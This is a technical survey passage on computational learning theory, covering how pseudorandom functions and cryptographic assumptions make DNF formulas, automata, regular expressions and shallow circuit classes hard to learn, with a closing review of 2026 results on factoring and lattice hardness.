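The construction is easier to describe for CNF formulas, which are ANDs of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. The negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula, so flipping all the labels turns a learner for one class into a learner for the other. Given any CNF formula φ on inputs x, the construction builds a larger formula φ′ whose input consists of x, a string y and a string z. φ′ equals 1 if φ(x) = 1, y is a valid signature on x, and z is a correct record of every step in the verification of y. The record is needed because a small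 CNF formula may be unable to verify a signature directly, but it can check a record one step at a time. For example, it can check that bit c is the AND of bits a and b using only the clauses (NOT c OR a), (NOT c OR b) and (c OR NOT a OR NOT b).

Now suppose that L learns CNF formulas with queries. The following learner uses L to learn φ without making any. It generates its own pair of keys, so it can sign whatever it likes. When it receives a random example of φ, it signs x, adds the record, and passes the longer string to L with the same label. When L makes a query, there are three cases:

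- If the signature or the record is invalid, the correct answer is 0.
- If they are valid and x has already appeared in an example, the learner looks up the label.
- If they are valid and x is new, the learner doesn't know the answer, but L has forged a signature.

The third case must be rare, since otherwise L could be used to break the signature scheme. To prove this, Angluin and Kharitonov run L so that it errs with probability at most 1/8 when all its queries are answered correctly. If the new learner nevertheless errs with probability above 1/4 on some formula and distribution, L must forge a signature with probability at least 1/8. The forger needs that formula and distribution stored as advice, so the one-way functions must resist circuits. Apart from forgeries, L can learn from its queries only what it could have computed from its random examples.

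The queries in this proof are useless because no one without the secret key can generate signed examples. But with encryption, Eve can generate examples herself. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help in learning DNF formulas when the learner can sample the distribution on its own.

They also did not determine which of the two alternatives holds. Later work suggests the second. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 that DNF formulas are hard to learn from random examples if no efficient algorithm can certify that typical random k-SAT formulas with many clauses have no solution. If suitable one-way functions also exist, DNF formulas are hard to learn with queries too.

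Queries do help if the formula has few terms. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) lists several algorithms that use queries to learn DNF formulas with s terms under any distribution, in time 2^s multiplied by a polynomial in n. This time is polynomial when s is log n, and *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) gives a faster algorithm. Servedio reports that, under an assumption of Daniely and Vardi (2021), formulas with log n terms are hard to learn from random examples. The signature argument doesn't apply to such small formulas because checking the signature adds far more than log n terms.

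### DNF formulas under the uniform distribution

Jeffrey Jackson found an algorithm, published in full in 1997, that uses queries to learn DNF formulas under the uniform distribution in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and the number of terms s. This doesn't conflict with the signature argument, because valid signatures are so rare among all strings that a constant hypothesis is almost always right on the signed formulas when the inputs are uniformly random.

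The algorithm relies on the fact that every DNF formula resembles some parity. Suppose that f has s terms and equals 1 on half of all inputs. Then at least one of its terms equals 1 on a fraction of at least 1/(2s) of the inputs. Each term is an average of parities on its own variables, some with their signs reversed. It follows that at least one of these parities, or its negation, agrees with f on a fraction of at least 1/2 + 1/(4s) of all inputs. For 100 terms this is 50.25%. (If f is far from balanced, a constant hypothesis already beats a coin toss.)

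Kushilevitz and Mansour, building on the work of Goldreich and Levin, had found a way to search the 2^n parities with queries. Their algorithm goes through the n positions and decides for each whether the hidden set includes it. The correlation of a parity with f is the fraction of inputs on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ. For each partial choice, the algorithm estimates the sum of the squared correlations of all parities that fit it, and drops the choice if the sum is too small. The squared correlations of all parities add up to 1, and the parity sought has a correlation of at least 1/(2s) in absolute value, so at most 4s² partial choices can reach the required level at any stage, or 40,000 for 100 terms.

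To estimate such a sum, the algorithm compares the values of f at two inputs that agree in every undecided position but may differ in the decided ones. Random examples almost never include such a pair while many positions remain undecided. Angluin's table also depends on comparing inputs that have different beginnings but the same ending.

In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) used this search to learn DNF formulas weakly. They described it as the first positive result for learning general DNF in polynomial time in a nontrivial model. Jackson then made the hypothesis accurate by boosting, which runs a weak learner repeatedly and gives more weight to inputs that earlier hypotheses got wrong. A weak learner that works only under the uniform distribution would fail on the reweighted inputs, so Jackson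 extended the search to handle the weights.

Whether a classical algorithm can efficiently learn DNF formulas from random examples alone, under the uniform distribution, remains an open problem. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of quantum learning, lists efficient classical algorithms only for learners with membership queries. The best known algorithms that use only random examples take quasi-polynomial time.

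### Examples in the worst possible order

Random examples can also help the learner. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary instead chooses the inputs and their order. The learner predicts each value before it sees the correct one, and it may make only polynomially many mistakes. Any efficient learner in this model can be converted into an efficient PAC learner. With unlimited computing time, the converse also holds for classes with short keys. The learner predicts the value given by the majority of the functions that are still possible, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them, and the learner makes at most k mistakes on a class with k-bit keys.

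Blum's *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* (1994) shows that the converse fails for efficient learners if one-way functions exist. It uses the GGM tree, which computes a pseudorandom function by following a path from a secret root label to a leaf. The leaves are numbered from left to right, and the value at a leaf is the last bit of its label. The input for leaf i consists of i and, wherever the path to i turns left, the label of the node that a right turn would have reached. In a tree of depth 4, for example, the path to leaf 0101 turns left at the first and third steps, so the input includes the labels of nodes 1 and 011. The label of node 1 determines the labels of leaves 1000 to 1111, and the label of node 011 determines those of leaves 0110 and 0111. Together these are the ten leaves to the right of 0101. The labels of leaf 0101 and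 the leaves to its left still look random. The target function is 1 on correctly formed inputs whose leaf has the value 1, and 0 on all other strings.

A PAC learner for this class collects (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random examples, or 461 for ε = δ = 0.01, and finds the leftmost leaf labelled 1 in its sample. It can then compute the correct value for every leaf further right, however far away, and it predicts 0 for every leaf further left. It errs only on leaves further left whose value is 1. With probability at least 1−δ, these leaves have total probability below ε.

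An adversary can present the leaves from right to left. Each new value then looks like a coin toss to the learner, which has seen only leaves further to the right, so the learner makes a mistake about half the time. Membership queries don't help, because the answer is always 0 unless the learner submits a correctly formed input, and for a leaf it hasn't reached, that would require labels it can't compute. Blum notes that queries fail for DNF formulas for a similar reason.

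Finite automata behave in the opposite way. They are hard to learn from random examples alone, but with queries they are learnable in the mistake-bound model, because Angluin's algorithm works even if an adversary picks the counterexamples. So neither setting is always easier than the other. Blum called his class "very non-natural" and knew of no natural class that separates the two models in the same direction as his.

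### Regular expressions

Regular expressions describe sets of strings using union, concatenation and repetition, and many programming languages use them to search text. They describe the same sets as finite automata, but Angluin's algorithm doesn't make them easy to learn, because its running time depends on the size of the automaton, and a short expression may need an enormous automaton. One example is the set of 40-bit strings in which, for some i from 1 to 20, the i-th bit of each half is 1. An expression can list the 20 possibilities. An automaton needs a different state for each possible first half, since any bit in that half may decide the outcome, and this takes 2^20 states, or about a million.

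*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, October 2025) proves that short regular expressions are hard to learn, both from random examples alone and with queries. For arbitrary distributions, the proof translates DNF formulas into regular expressions. The term "x1 AND NOT x3 AND x4" on four variables becomes 1(0∨1)01, where (0∨1) allows either bit, and the union of such expressions represents the whole formula. A formula with m terms on n variables gives an expression of length on the order of mn. So short regular expressions are as hard to learn as DNF formulas, and Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem extends the hardness to learners with queries.

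This translation would prove nothing for random examples under the uniform distribution, because no one knows whether DNF formulas are hard to learn in that setting. Attias and colleagues instead assume that certain pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

In the following table, "hard" means that no efficient learner exists under suitable assumptions, and all formulas, automata and expressions have size polynomial in n.

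| Class | Examples, any distribution | Examples, uniform | Queries, any distribution | Queries, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | hard | hard | easy | easy |
| DNF formulas | hard | open | hard | easy |
| Regular expressions | hard | hard | hard | open |
| Regular expressions with intersection or complement | hard | hard | hard | hard |

The last row follows from Kharitonov's result on Boolean formulas. An expression with union and intersection can copy any formula step by step, using union for OR and intersection for AND. Complement can replace intersection, because complement and union together can express it. Plain expressions lack both intersection and complement, and Attias and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm or proof of hardness for learning them with queries under the uniform distribution.

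## How simple an unlearnable circuit can be

The GGM construction places a PRF among the polynomial-size circuits, but its circuits are deep: the longest chain of gates from input to output grows with the length of the input. Shallower circuits might be easier to learn. A fast learner for a class of circuits proves that the class contains no PRF, and a PRF in the class proves that it has no fast learner, so since 1989 researchers have closed in on the boundary from both sides. They have concentrated on four classes of polynomial-size circuits, each of which contains the one before it:

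- AC0 circuits have constant depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- AC0[2] circuits may also use parity gates.
- TC0 circuits have constant depth and use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 circuits use gates with two inputs and have depth proportional to log n. They compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas.

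The learners and hardness results below are for the uniform distribution.

### Estimating correlations with small parities

In 1989 Linial, Mansour and Nisan found an algorithm that learns AC0 circuits from random examples in quasi-polynomial time. Like Jackson's algorithm for DNF formulas, it uses the correlation of the target f with each parity (agreements minus disagreements, as a fraction of all inputs). There is one correlation c_S for each set S of positions. Together these 2^n numbers, also called the Fourier coefficients of f, determine f. To see how, write +1 for the value 0 and −1 for the value 1, and let χ_S(x) be the parity on S in this notation. Then

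f(x) = Σ c_S χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all sets S.

The majority of three bits, for example, has correlation 1/2 with each single bit, −1/2 with the parity of all three, and 0 with the other four parities. A learner that knew only the three single-bit correlations would compute (χ_1 + χ_2 + χ_3)/2, which differs from the majority but has the same sign on all eight inputs.

An AC0 circuit has little correlation with large parities. Its squared correlations with all parities sum to 1, and Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that for a circuit with s gates and depth d, the parities on more than k positions contribute at most ε to this sum, where k is on the order of (log(s/ε))^d. This is because setting most of the inputs to random values almost always reduces such a circuit to a function of very few of the remaining inputs, whereas a parity still depends on all of its positions that are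 left.

The learner therefore ignores the large parities:

1. Draw m random examples.
2. For every set S of at most k positions, estimate c_S from the examples on which the parity agrees with the label.
3. Output the hypothesis that adds up the estimates times χ_S(x) and takes the sign.

Call the sum in the last step g(x). Wherever its sign is wrong, f and g differ by at least 1, so the error of the hypothesis is at most the average of (f − g)². That average equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. Suppose the ignored parities contribute at most ε/2, and let N be the number of small sets. If every estimate is within √(ε/(2N)) of the true value, the small sets also contribute at most ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at least 1−δ as soon as

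m ≥ (4N/ε) ln(2N/δ).

The same examples work for every set. With n = 100, ε = δ = 0.1 and k = 3, there are 166,751 sets and the bound is about 100 million examples, rising to about 3 billion for k = 4. The number of sets, N, is at most about n^k, and since k is a power of log n, the running time is quasi-polynomial.

The theorem about large parities also gives a test for randomness that needs only two queries. The test queries f at a random input, flips one random position, and queries again. A parity on S changes its value only if the flipped position belongs to S, which has probability |S|/n. For a general f, the probability of a change is the average of |S|/n over all sets S, weighted by the squared correlation of f with the parity on S. This is at most k/n + ε for an AC0 circuit and 1/2 for a random function. With n = 10,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the probability is at most 2% for the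 circuit, compared with 50% for a random function. Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting*, point out that two queries are therefore enough to distinguish any AC0 function from a random one, so AC0 contains no PRF.

### A key so short that constant depth suffices

The algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan learns AC0 circuits of depth d in time 2^((log n)^(αd)) for some constant α, which is more than polynomial. Kharitonov gave evidence in 1993 that no algorithm can do much better, even with queries.

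His functions take their values from the generator of Blum, Blum and Shub. The key contains a Blum integer N = pq and a square x_0 modulo N. Repeated squaring modulo N gives x_1, x_2 and so on, and the generator outputs the last bit of each number, starting with x_0. For N = 33 and x_0 = 4, the numbers are 4, 16, 25 and 31, after which the sequence repeats, and the bits are 0, 0, 1, 1.

A circuit can compute x_i directly, without computing the numbers in between. Let M be the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, which is 10 in the example. Then x_i is x_0 raised to the power 2^i mod M, reduced mod N. For i = 3 this gives 4^8 = 65,536, which leaves remainder 31. To get the exponent, the circuit can store the numbers 2^(2^j) mod M and multiply those that correspond to the 1s in the binary form of i. It can then store the powers x_0^(2^j) mod N and multiply those that correspond to the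 1s in the binary form of the exponent. The computation is two products of stored numbers, and both NC1 and TC0 circuits can multiply many numbers. Kharitonov concludes that if factoring Blum integers is hard, no efficient learner with queries even weakly learns either class.

For AC0 he makes the key much shorter. Suppose that factoring an m-bit Blum integer takes time 2^(m^c) for some c > 0, and choose m = (log n)^γ for a constant γ. If c = 1/4 and γ = 8, then m^c = (log n)², so breaking the generator takes time n^(log n), which is more than any polynomial. (In this version the output is the parity of a secret random subset of the bits of x_i, for which the security proof loses less.)

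The last step is to fit the function into constant depth. An NC1 circuit with about m inputs has depth a·log m = aγ·log log n for some constant a, so it splits into aγ layers, each log log n deep. Since every gate has two inputs, a wire at the top of a layer depends on at most log n wires at the bottom, and its value is therefore an OR of at most n conjunctions of those wires. Replacing every layer with these ORs of conjunctions gives an AC0 circuit of polynomial size and depth about 2aγ.

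Both the depth and the attacker's running time, 2^((log n)^(cγ)), now depend on γ. This gives Kharitonov's theorem that, for large enough d, weakly learning AC0 circuits of depth d takes time 2^((log n)^(βd)), where β depends on c but not on d. This lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, with a different constant. It implies that no single bound of the form n^((log n)^C) covers AC0 circuits of every depth. The lower bound also applies to the number of examples, but only for learners that run within the time limit. A slower learner could factor N and then need very few examples.

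The result is compatible with the two-query test because Kharitonov's functions depend on at most (log n)^γ of the n input bits, and functions that don't depend on most of their input bits can be hard to learn without being pseudorandom.

His proof for TC0 and NC1 has a different limitation. His functions are built from a pseudorandom string whose polynomial length depends on the learner's running time, so a learner with a larger polynomial running time can memorise the whole string. With a PRF, the same targets defeat every polynomial-time learner.

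### Secrets in the exponent

The first PRF in TC0 came in 1997 from Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*. The key contains two primes P and Q, where Q divides P − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo P repeat after exactly Q steps. It also contains n + 1 random numbers a_0, a_1, …, a_n modulo Q. The value at an n-bit input x is

F(x) = g^(a_0 · a_1^(x_1) · a_2^(x_2) ⋯ a_n^(x_n)) mod P,

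so the exponent is a_0 times the product of those a_i for which x_i = 1.

For example, let P = 23, Q = 11 and g = 2, and let the secret numbers be 3, 5, 2 and 7. At the input 101, the exponent is 3 · 5 · 7 = 105, which is 6 modulo 11, and the value is 2^6 = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. The function's values at the eight inputs from 000 to 111 are, in order, 8, 12, 18, 6, 16, 18, 3 and 2.

The security proof uses the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody who sees g, g^a and g^b for random a and b can efficiently tell g^(ab) from g^c for a random c. This would be false if the powers of g ran through all P − 1 nonzero residues, because one could then tell whether an exponent is even by checking whether the power is a square. The product ab is even three quarters of the time, but c is even only half the time. Choosing a g with prime order Q prevents this kind of test.

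Naor and Reingold describe their function as a generalisation of the GGM tree. The root has the label g^(a_0). On level i, the left child of a node labelled g^b keeps that label, and the right child gets g^(a_i·b). This pair looks like two independent random labels to someone who sees g^(a_i) but not a_i, which is the property GGM requires of a generator. But the key holder knows all the a_i and can replace the walk down the tree with a single product, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

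Their proof also loses less security than GGM's. From one triple g^a, g^b, g^c, a distinguisher can make as many new ones as it needs by choosing random d and e and computing

g^(bd + e) and g^(cd + ae).

If c = ab, the second exponent is a times the first. Otherwise, the two are independent and uniformly random. The proof can therefore treat all the nodes on a level together, so it loses a factor of n instead of n times the number of queries. For 128-bit inputs and 2^20 queries, the factor is 2^7 instead of 2^27.

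To evaluate the function, a circuit multiplies the selected a_i modulo Q and then multiplies the stored powers g^(2^j) that correspond to the 1s in the binary form of the result. As in Kharitonov's functions, both steps are products of stored numbers, which majority gates can compute in constant depth. A majority gate with some inputs fixed to constants checks whether at least t of its other inputs are 1, and a few layers of such gates can add many numbers at once. To compute a product, the circuit works modulo many small primes in parallel and turns multiplication into addition. For example, every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3. To multiply 6, 4 and 5, the circuit looks up that they are 3^3, 3^4 and 3^5, adds the exponents to get 12, and looks up that 3^12 is 1. The remainders modulo enough small primes determine the full product by the Chinese remainder theorem.

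Krause and Lucks later reduced the number of layers to four and proved that two layers of majority gates are too few for any PRF.

The values of F are numbers modulo P, and a hash function turns them into strings of bits. A second version by Naor and Reingold returns single bits and assumes only that factoring Blum integers is hard. It works modulo a Blum integer N, and the input bit at each position determines which of two secret numbers it uses there. It outputs the parity of a secret random subset of the bits of the result. So under that assumption, TC0 contains a PRF with one-bit values.

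### Rounding in place of noise

A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to solve both factoring and Diffie–Hellman efficiently. In 2012 Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen instead built a PRF in TC0 from a lattice problem, starting from learning with errors (LWE). LWE has a fixed modulus q and a secret vector s. Each sample consists of a random vector a and the number ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo q, where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and e is a small random error. The samples are believed to look random, although without the errors Gaussian elimination would find s from a few of them, as it does for a hidden parity.

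A PRF must give the same answer whenever a query is repeated, so it can't add a fresh random error each time. Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen instead divide the range from 0 to q − 1 into p equal intervals and output only the number of the interval that contains ⟨a, s⟩. This rounding discards the low-order digits, where the error would have been. Adding an error of size at most B before rounding changes the result only if ⟨a, s⟩ lies within B of a boundary, which happens with probability at most 2Bp/q. For q = 2^64, B = 8 and p = 2, that is 2^(−59). The security proof can therefore add the errors with no noticeable effect and then use the assumption that noisy samples look random.

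The function has the same form as Naor and Reingold's. It multiplies a public element by the secrets s_i for which x_i = 1, and rounds the result. The multiplication takes place in a ring of polynomials, so the underlying problem is called Ring-LWE. In the proof, later secrets multiply the errors from earlier steps, so the errors grow. The modulus must therefore be larger than the original noise by more than any polynomial factor, and a higher ratio makes the underlying problem easier to solve. For more than a decade, no one knew whether one could avoid both the ring and the high ratio.

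### From random examples to queries at the same depth

*Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, August 2026) removed both for NC1 by showing how to convert any weak PRF into a PRF whose circuits are at most a constant factor deeper.

A common shortcut is to hash the input and apply the weak PRF to the result, in the hope that the hashed inputs look random enough. Ding and colleagues note that nobody has proved this secure without further assumptions. They use a tree instead, so they must deal with its depth.

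Let λ be the length of the key. With Levin's hashing method, it is enough to handle inputs slightly longer than log λ bits. If every node has λ children, each level uses log λ bits of the hashed input, and the number of levels ℓ can grow arbitrarily slowly. A weak PRF W computes the children's labels. For each level, the key contains a pool of λ random inputs r_1, …, r_λ. The j-th child of a node labeled y has the label W_y(r_j), so each label is the key for the next evaluation. Security at random inputs is enough because an adversary never chooses the inputs of W.

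If each evaluation has depth c·log λ, the whole path has depth ℓ·c·log λ. This is just too much for NC1, since ℓ is not constant. Ding and colleagues therefore taper the tree: each label has only the square root of its parent's length. The labels have λ, λ^(1/2), λ^(1/4) bits and so on, and the depths add up to

c·log λ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) < 2c·log λ.

For λ = 65,536, the first three labels have 65,536, 256 and 16 bits. Selecting the right r_j on every level adds depth on the order of log λ in total, because the hashed input is available from the start and the circuit can make all the selections in parallel.

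The short labels create a new problem for the security proof. Near the bottom of a large tree, a label has fewer than λ^δ bits for every fixed δ > 0, and an attacker running in time polynomial in λ may break W with such a short key. The proof therefore treats the top and bottom of the tree differently, so that it doesn't rely on W near the bottom.

At the top of the tree, the proof uses the GGM hybrid argument. Two given queries follow the same path for the first t levels with probability λ^(−t), so if an adversary makes q queries, the probability that some pair does is at most (q²/2)·λ^(−t). This is at most 1/2 when t = 2·log q/log λ. Since q is polynomial in λ, t is a constant, and the labels on the first t levels still have at least λ^c bits for some constant c > 0. Ordinary polynomial security of W is therefore enough to replace the labels at level t with random strings.

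Below that, each query usually has its own random label, and the proof only requires that the remaining steps keep uniformly random labels uniformly random. To guarantee this, Ding and colleagues include a random string ρ in the key of W and add it to the output bit by bit, modulo 2. For any fixed input, a random key then gives an exactly uniform output, even if W is completely insecure. So the final values are also uniform and independent.

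Queries may still fail to separate in a single tree with probability up to 1/2. The construction therefore combines λ independent trees in the same bitwise way, and the result is random if the queries separate in at least one tree. The probability that they separate in none is at most 2^(−λ). Adaptive queries don't help, because whether they separate depends only on the hash keys, and the answers reveal nothing about those keys as long as the queries separate.

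The theorem guarantees little for practical key lengths. Ding and colleagues set the number of levels to log log log λ, rounded up. With that choice, the proof covers λ queries once λ exceeds 65,536. Covering λ² queries takes five levels, which requires λ to exceed 2^65,536.

The asymptotic statement matters most for learning theory. If NC1 contains a weak PRF, a function family that is pseudorandom against random examples, it also contains a family that is pseudorandom against queries. So a proof that NC1 is hard to learn from random examples because it contains a weak PRF also shows, through a different family, that NC1 is hard to learn even with queries. Hardness doesn't carry over this way for finite automata, which are hard to learn without queries but easy to learn with them.

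The original family may be easy to learn with queries. Suppose we change a weak PRF so that its values at the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on are the bits of its key. Random examples almost never include these inputs, so the family remains a weak PRF, but a learner can recover the key by querying them. The tree converts even this family into a PRF, because its pool of random inputs almost certainly contains none of the inputs that reveal the key.

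With this method, Ding and colleagues obtain PRFs in NC1 from three standard assumptions. The first is LWE without a ring and with a modulus only polynomially larger than the noise. For this assumption they also had to construct the weak PRF. Its circuit computes the errors itself, and the hard part was doing this in less than logarithmic depth. The second is learning parity with noise (LPN), in which the learner sees random examples of a hidden parity and a small fraction of the labels are wrong. The third is the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, that it is hard to compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b. This assumption is weaker than the decisional version, since anyone who can compute g^(ab) can also recognise it.

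The method needs at least logarithmic depth, so it does not apply to TC0 or AC0[2]. There may be weak PRFs in constant depth that no one can convert.

### Adding parity gates

AC0[2], which adds parity gates to AC0, lies between AC0 and TC0. A single parity gate is enough to make the learner of Linial, Mansour and Nisan fail, because the parity of all n bits has correlation 0 with the parity of any smaller set of them. But Razborov and Smolensky showed in 1987 that AC0[2] circuits can be approximated by low-degree polynomials modulo 2, which are sums modulo 2 of conjunctions of a few variables. Their method replaces an OR of many bits with the parities of a few random subsets. If all the bits are 0, every parity is 0. Otherwise, each parity is 1 with probability 1/2, so ten parities are all 0 with probability 1/1024. Combining the ten parities takes a polynomial of degree 10, however many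 bits the OR has. For a circuit with s gates and depth d, the resulting degree k is on the order of (log s)^d.

One can use queries to test whether a function is a polynomial of low degree. A polynomial of degree 1 satisfies f(x) + f(x + a) + f(x + b) + f(x + a + b) = 0, with all sums modulo 2, which generalises the check used for parities. For degree k, the corresponding sum of 2^(k+1) values is also 0. More robust tests also work for functions that are only close to such a polynomial, and a random function fails them. Since k is a power of log s, the number of queries is quasi-polynomial. In 2016 Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova turned this test into a learner for AC0[2] that uses quasi-polynomially many queries.

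So no PRF in AC0[2] can have subexponential security, but Viola showed in 2013 how to get weaker security. His construction hashes the n-bit input down to (log n)^γ bits, then applies a TC0 function that has subexponential security. As in Kharitonov's construction, the function fits into constant depth because its input is so short. Parity gates can compute the hash because each of its bits can be the parity of a random subset of the input bits. Every input bit can now affect the output, so the two-query test no longer distinguishes the function from a random one. The result is secure against attackers with some quasi-polynomial running time. If factoring is subexponentially hard, AC0[2] therefore contains a PRF and AC0 does not, although neither class has a polynomial-time learner.

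With such a short key, though, an attacker can search all the keys in quasi-polynomial time after seeing only a few values. Ball and colleagues asked whether AC0[2] could do better if one limits the number of queries but not, to the same degree, the computing time. Any test for degree k needs on the order of 2^k queries, so an attacker restricted to fewer queries can't use the known method. They propose a function whose key consists of an invertible N × N matrix A of bits and a string b of N bits. To evaluate it at x:

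1. Compute y = Ax + b modulo 2.
2. Split y into ℓ blocks, and each block into m groups of w bits.
3. For each block, take the AND of every group and then the OR of these results.
4. Output the parity of the ℓ block values.

For instance, if ℓ, m and w are all 2 and y is 1101 0110, the first block gives 1 because its first group is 11, the second block gives 0, and the output is 1.

The final parity is there to defeat a query attack that broke a 2014 proposal by Akavia and colleagues. Their function uses a single block and adds one further bit of the transformed input. It is a plausible weak PRF against polynomial-time attackers, but it has a noticeable correlation with some parity, which a learner with queries can find using the Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm. Taking the parity of several blocks multiplies their correlations. A block of 22 groups of 5 bits equals 1 with probability 0.503,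 and its correlation with any parity is at most about 0.032. For ten such blocks the maximum is about 0.032^10, or 10^(−15). The secret matrix doesn't affect this maximum, because it only changes which parity has which correlation.

Ball and colleagues conjecture that for some c > 0, no attacker with running time 2^(κ^c) and κ^((log κ)^c) queries has an advantage above 2^(−κ^c), where κ is the key length. They consider any c below 1/4 feasible. For ℓ = 128 and blocks of 128 bits, their results are consistent with security against 2^128 steps and 2^30 queries. They base the conjecture on the function's resistance to several known kinds of attack, such as searches for correlated parities or low-degree polynomials. No one has derived its security from a standard problem.

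If the conjecture holds, a learner for AC0[2] needs more than a certain quasi-polynomial number of queries, even if it can run for subexponential time. The circuits are close to the simplest possible. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Ball and colleagues prove that a single parity gate applied to the outputs of several AC0 circuits cannot compute a PRF, because polynomially many queries distinguish the result from a random function. Circuits with parity gates only at the bottom are conjectured to have a noticeable correlation with some parity, which would rule them out too. The new function has parity gates at both the top and the bottom.

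They also show that a single explicit function family in AC0[2] is a PRF if AC0[2] contains any PRF. Anyone trying to prove that AC0[2] contains none could therefore focus on breaking that family.

### The assumptions in late 2026

AI systems contributed to several attacks on the underlying problems in the autumn of 2026, but none of the attacks produced a fast classical algorithm for factoring or LWE.

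Hardness results for learning depend on how the computation needed to factor a number grows with its length, so records at fixed lengths do not affect them. In September, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that he used Claude to adapt existing software for graphics processors, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys, but keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

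A faster factoring algorithm would weaken the hardness results that assume factoring is hard. The best classical method, the number field sieve, takes roughly 2^(m^(1/3)) time for an m-bit number, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) cites Charles Guillemet, Ledger's technology chief, on six AI-generated papers from Google about this method. He noted that they prove its running time without unproven assumptions but do not make it faster. OpenAI or Anthropic was also rumoured to have found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November.

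The hardness results depend on assumptions of different strengths about factoring. Kharitonov's lower bound for AC0 needs factoring to take time 2^(m^c), so a quasi-polynomial factoring algorithm would remove its basis. The hardness of TC0 for polynomial-time learners would still hold, since it requires only that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Something similar has now happened to Ring-LWE, but only for quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for lattices with a certain algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as n^(O(log n)) if the number of structured components is fixed and their size n grows. The algorithm covers some versions of Ring-LWE, and Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that one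 can no longer consider Ring-LWE hard for quantum computers. The attack is far from practical, as CIRG estimate that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest parameters in current encryption standards.

The quasi-polynomial quantum attack rules out subexponential security for Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen's function over the rings the attack covers, but it does not rule out polynomial security. Such a function also can't be shrunk to fit into AC0 and remain secure against quantum attackers. With m = (log n)^γ, the attack takes time 2^(c(log log n)²) for some constant c, which is less than n for large n.

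For classical learners, CIRG report that Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, but also mention recent classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly subexponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. Polynomial-time learners are still ruled out under both kinds of attack.

Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which underlie LWE without a ring, and CIRG regard this as meaningful evidence for the security of those lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks had previously ignored the algebraic structure, and that the new algorithm gains its advantage by exploiting it. The LWE-based function of Ding and colleagues has no such structure. It is a PRF in NC1 that may resist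 quantum attackers, which Naor and Reingold's function cannot do.

Even completely breaking one assumption would not produce a learner for a whole class. An algorithm for factoring would break the functions based on factoring, but TC0 and NC1 also contain functions based on other problems. The following table summarizes what is known about learning each class under the uniform distribution.

| Class | Best known learner | PRF | Assumption |
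|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | quasi-polynomial time, random examples | none, but Kharitonov's functions rule out polynomial-time learners | factoring takes time 2^(m^c) |
| AC0[2] | quasi-polynomial time, queries | Viola: secure against quasi-polynomial time | subexponential hardness of factoring, decisional Diffie–Hellman or Ring-LWE |
| AC0[2] with fewer queries | none known | Ball and colleagues: subexponential security | security of the function itself |
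| TC0 | no quasi-polynomial learner known | Naor and Reingold | decisional Diffie–Hellman or factoring |
| TC0 | as above | Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen | Ring-LWE with a modulus far above the noise |
| NC1 | no quasi-polynomial learner known | Ding and colleagues | LWE, LPN or computational Diffie–Hellman |
| Polynomial-size circuits | no quasi-polynomial learner known | GGM | any one-way function |

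## Whether unlearnable classes give pseudorandom functions in return

A class that contains a PRF has no efficient learner. Nobody has proved the converse, that every class without a polynomial-time learner contains a PRF. The known partial converses either assume that random targets are hard to learn, or apply only to learners and distinguishers that have far more than polynomial time.

### A different hard target for every learner

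A class is unlearnable if every efficient learner fails on at least one target, which may be rare and may differ from learner to learner. A PRF requires a single distribution of targets that an efficient program can sample and on which every efficient distinguisher fails. Blum, Furst and colleagues, in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993), illustrate the difference with DNF formulas of at most n² terms. A learner that succeeded on all of these formulas when n is even, and on all but a few scattered ones when n is odd, would not learn the class, but it would break almost any cryptographic system that used a random formula as its secret.

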